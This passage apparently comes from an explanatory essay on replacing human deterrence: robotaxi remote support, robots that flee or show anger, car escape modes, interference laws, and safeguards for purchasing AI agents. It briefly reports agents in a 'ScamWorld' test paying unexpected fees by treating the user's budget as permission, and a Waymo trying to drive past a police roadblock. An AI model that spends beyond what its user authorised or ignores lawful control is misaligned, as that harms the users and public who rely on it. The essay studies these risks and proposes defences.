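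Markey's office was particularly concerned about network delays, which ranged on average from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Such delays could matter a good deal for remote driving, but they hardly matter during an attack like the one in which a man hit a window for six minutes. None of the companies seems to have published how long it takes a person to notice an attack, understand it and get the police there, which would be more useful to know.

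California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. When officials close an area in an emergency, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. These rules should help a firefighter who finds a driverless taxi in the way, but the deadlines don't apply to calls from riders.

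When a car has no driver, other road users may also have nobody to ask what is wrong. *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes at a junction behind two stopped Waymos and eventually called the police.

Remote support staff can also call for help when nobody needs it. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep in a robotaxi and woke when Los Angeles firefighters opened the door to ask whether he was all right. A taxi driver would have woken him. If remote staff can't wake a passenger, they have to choose between ignoring someone who may be seriously ill and sending a fire crew to someone who may only be asleep.

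Remote staff can also make mistakes that endanger others. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

### Robots that retreat or get angry

Researchers have tested both retreat and resistance on small robots. One team gave a robot in a Japanese shopping mall a statistical model of when children were likely to abuse it. When the risk was high, the robot moved away, for example to a more crowded part of the mall, and it was abused less. Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, point out that the robot had to stop working to escape, so the children still disrupted its work. This is less of a problem for a taxi with a rider aboard, since it is supposed to drive away anyway.

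Nishiwaki and colleagues tested displays of anger instead. In their laboratory, 23 Japanese schoolchildren each met four versions of a patrolling robot, which an adult helper had encouraged them to obstruct. One version asked politely to pass. The other three acted furious, quietly angry or scolding if a child kept blocking the way. The furious version turned from side to side, swung its arm and raised its voice.

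The children blocked the polite robot 4.65 times on average and the furious one 2.91 times, or 37 per cent less often. The other two kinds of anger had no significant effect. The total time the children spent blocking the robot did not fall significantly even with the furious version, apparently because a few children ignored every version. Thirteen children said they were curious about or amused by the robot's behaviour. One explained why the threat was weak, saying, "Robots do not hit, but a person might."

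The robot was also slow to become angry. Its anger rose by 2 points for every second that a child blocked it, so a calm robot took 32.5 seconds to reach mild anger (65 points) and 47.5 seconds to reach strong anger (95 points). Nishiwaki and colleagues consider this fast and recommend a slower rise in public places, to avoid frightening children unnecessarily. A thief might take such a robot's cargo while it is still making polite requests. They also ask who would be responsible if an angry robot badly frightened a child.

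A gentler approach is for the robot to stop interacting with people who mistreat it. IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn* reports on a robot that did this with children. Its developers found that this worked better than reacting to the abuse, whereas warning sounds on another robot failed. The method depends on the child wanting to play, so it may not deter someone who stops a taxi for amusement, because that person already enjoys seeing it do nothing.

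### Escape modes for cars

After crowds burned Waymos in Los Angeles in June 2025, Aragon Research's *When Robotaxis Get Attacked* proposed a "Danger Escape Mode". The car would look for signs of an attack, such as people approaching in a hostile way or throwing things, then drive to a safe place, turning round or mounting a kerb if necessary. It could break minor traffic rules but would still avoid harming pedestrians. Aragon Research offers no test of the idea, and no company seems to have published one.

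A car surrounded by a crowd can't escape without pushing into somebody, even if it moves slowly. People at the back may also keep those in front from getting out of the way. If the car must not touch anyone, it has to leave before the crowd closes in, when there is much less evidence that an attack is coming.

Acting early would produce many false alarms. Suppose, with invented rates, that one ride in 100,000 involves an attack, and that the software recognises 95 per cent of attacks but mistakes one harmless ride in 1,000 for an attack. In a week with 400,000 rides:

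4 attacks × 0.95 = 3.8 real escapes

about 400,000 harmless rides ÷ 1,000 = 400 false escapes

About 99 per cent of the escapes would be from football fans, street parties or other harmless crowds. A car that mounted a kerb to get away from them could hurt someone who had no reason to expect it. The false-alarm rate would have to be 100 times lower for false escapes to be about as rare as real ones.

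Adversaries could also trigger a car's flee mode deliberately. Once people know what sets it off, a prankster can send the car onto the pavement for fun, and a robber may be able to influence where it goes. Making the response less predictable would help against the robber but would also make the car more dangerous to everyone nearby.

The car would also have to tell attackers from police officers. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that California banned Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, including one in which a Waymo tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. The company then recalled its cars because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where someone was directing traffic by hand. Software that misjudges roadblocks probably shouldn't be allowed to break traffic rules whenever other vehicles box it in.

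An aggressive escape could give people a legal excuse to smash the car. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) explains that American law generally allows people to defend themselves if they reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent and respond in proportion. A mistaken belief can still be reasonable. A robot is property and has no right to defend itself, so a person may be justified in destroying it over a fairly small threat. One of the paper's examples is a delivery robot that quietly follows someone walking home alone at night and then speeds up to pass. A two-tonne car that suddenly moves towards people would be much more frightening.

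Zhu and colleagues recommend that companies publicly promise to put people's safety before the robot's. This is the right priority, but adversaries also learn from the promise that the machine won't resist. Their analysis covers ground robots without passengers. A rider under attack has a right of self-defence, but Zhu and colleagues expect the law to give machines much less latitude to defend people.

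Some options are milder than sounding the horn or reversing. Tesla's remote staff could in principle move a car away from a threat at low speed. Specially trained Waymo staff can prompt a stopped car to move at 2 miles per hour, but the company reserves this tool for getting cars onto the shoulder of a fast road and, as of February 2026, had used it only in training.

Keeping a car away from trouble is easier than getting it out. UCLA IoES's *Rajit Gadh for the The San Francisco Standard* reports that an engineering professor expects companies to keep cars out of areas with unrest, as Waymo did in Los Angeles, and to add sensors that detect heat and odours. But keeping cars away also means that people who live in the area or are trying to escape the unrest can't order one.

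### Laws against interference

A law can raise the penalty for attacking an empty car, and existing laws already cover some attacks. California's Vehicle Code forbids anyone to tamper wilfully with a vehicle without the owner's consent, or to climb onto one in order to damage it, whether or not a driver is present. Colorado's offence of criminal tampering covers tampering with someone else's property to cause inconvenience or annoyance. It doesn't require damage, although a court might not agree that boxing a car in or egging it counts as tampering.

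In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it a crime to interfere intentionally with a motor vehicle when any reasonable person would see that this is dangerous. Making a driverless car stop on a fast road would probably be a crime under the Act, but placing a cone on the car in a quiet side street might not. In 2022, the law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland recommended a more serious offence for cases where interference with an automated vehicle leads to death or serious injury.

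Nobody has made a good comparison of attacks before and after such a law, so its deterrent effect is unknown. That effect is probably small where the police can't identify the attacker or nobody wants to pursue the case.

Changing who can complain might therefore achieve more than raising the maximum sentence. After the attack on Sherman Watson, the police investigation depended on whether the car's owner wanted to press charges. It shouldn't depend on that when a rider is inside. Legislators could let the rider's complaint suffice and require the company to preserve the video and give it to investigators, which would cost the company little.

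The loss of privacy could be greater. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week with cameras running, and Hawkins notes that they also have microphones in the cabin. If the police could easily obtain any recording, the fleet would become a surveillance network covering everyone it passes. A narrower rule could release only the minutes around a reported attack. Companies also have a commercial reason to be careful, because riders may not want to use a service that reports on them. Ars Technica's *Two teens learn the hard way not to do toy gun drive-bys* (2026) mentions a story on Reddit about two men whom Waymo reported merely for drinking.

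Companies can also punish some offenders themselves by closing their accounts. Like the punishment in the bridge game, this works only on people who expect to deal with the company's cars again.

### Limits, mandates and delays in transactions

The main human function missing from AI agents that handle purchasing or customer service is doubt. Developers can train a model to be more suspicious, and they can also enforce rules outside the model that it can't change. The Instagram takeovers are the best real-world evidence for such rules, because the hackers said that an additional login check defeated their method.

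A spending limit is the simplest rule. In ScamWorld, some agents treated the user's budget as permission to pay unexpected fees, so a limit written into the request offers little protection. A limit set by the bank or card company applies whatever the agent believes. It reduces the loss from a scam but does not help the agent recognise one.

A signed mandate is a digital record of what the user has authorised, which a shop or bank can check for alterations. Google announced a system that uses these mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. A user who is present signs the exact basket and price, while a user who wants the agent to buy something later signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. If the payment system enforces the signed basket, a shop can't add an item or raise the total afterwards. But a mandate is still valid if the shop is fake, so it doesn't stop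 a user from authorising payment for a coat that will never arrive.

Verified identities address part of that problem. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, also from 2025, helps shops tell approved agents from malicious bots. Buyers also need proof that a shop belongs to the company it claims to represent. Such proof would expose a copy of Aldi's website, but not a dishonest shop trading under its own registered name. No published field trial seems to have measured how much fraud any of these systems prevents.

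Waiting periods give people time to notice what the agent missed. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A company could similarly hold unusual refunds overnight and compare them with claims from other conversations, as a clerk might ask a colleague about a familiar story. Honest customers would have to wait too. In Project Vend, required checks also lengthened the delivery times the agent promised, and the shop lost less money, though the developers changed several other things at the same time.

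### How many purchases a person should approve

In many designs, the user must approve any purchase above a certain price. A low threshold may not be safer, because people who receive too many requests stop reading them.

Let x be the price of a purchase, f the share of purchases that are scams, r the probability that a person recognises a scam when asked, and c the cost of the person's time. An approval is worth asking for when the expected saving exceeds that cost:

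f × r × x > c, and so x > c ÷ (f × r)

In this invented example, an agent's users make 10,000 purchases, 8,000 of them at $20, 1,500 at $100 and 500 at $400. In each group, 0.4 per cent are scams. Without approvals, the users lose $640, $600 and $800 on the three groups, a total of $2,040. Each approval takes half a minute of a user's time, worth 25 cents. The users recognise 60 per cent of scams when they receive 500 requests, 30 per cent when they receive 2,000, and 5 per cent when they receive all 10,000.

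| Approval needed | Requests | Scams recognised | Loss prevented | Cost of time | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $200 | 500 | 60% | $480 | $125 | +$355 |
| Above $50 | 2,000 | 30% | $420 | $500 | −$80 |
| Always | 10,000 | 5% | $102 | $2,500 | −$2,398 |

Lowering the threshold from $200 to $50 quadruples the number of requests and prevents less fraud, because users then approve 70 per cent of the scams they see. This is consistent with the formula. An attentive user who recognises 60 per cent of scams (r) should be asked to approve purchases above about $104. For a user who recognises only 5 per cent, an approval request isn't worth the time below $1,250.

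People do click through warnings, but how often depends on the design. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded responses to more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only a third of Firefox's. These figures can't be used as r for a shopping agent, because browsers and their users have changed since then and a request to pay is not a browser warning. They do suggest that wording and layout matter. A request stating that the shop's web address is 12 days old should work better than a button marked "Approve".

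Fraudsters will also learn the threshold. In the example, the two $400 scams cost users $320 on average after approvals. If both fraudsters cut their price to $199, nobody reviews the purchases and the users lose $398. That is still about half of the $800 they would have lost without a threshold, so the threshold also works as a spending limit. But a fraudster could take several payments of $199, so the limit has to cover the total paid to a new shop over some period, not just each payment.

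### Functions and their substitutes

The table rates the evidence that each substitute deters or stops attacks in practice.

| What the person did | Substitute | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnessed the attack and identified the attacker | Cameras | Four decades of camera evaluations; Poyner's buses | Moderate for theft and damage, weak for violence |
| Made the offender feel judged | Machines that watch or comment | Small experiments with conflicting results | Weak |
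| Resisted | Robots that show anger or stop playing | Nishiwaki and colleagues' 23 children; one robot tortoise | Weak |
| Moved away from trouble | Robots that retreat; escape modes for cars | One robot in a shopping mall; no public test with cars | Weak for robots, none for cars |
| Summoned help | Remote support | Arrests of riders in 2026; company statements | Moderate for riders, weak for attackers outside |
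| Could become a victim, which raised the penalty | Laws against interference | No comparison of attacks before and after a law | None |
| Doubted a suspicious request | Fixed checks, spending limits and signed mandates | The Instagram takeovers; no field trials of mandates | Moderate for login checks, weak for the rest |
| Paused before paying | Waiting periods and human approval | Browser warnings; invented examples | Weak |
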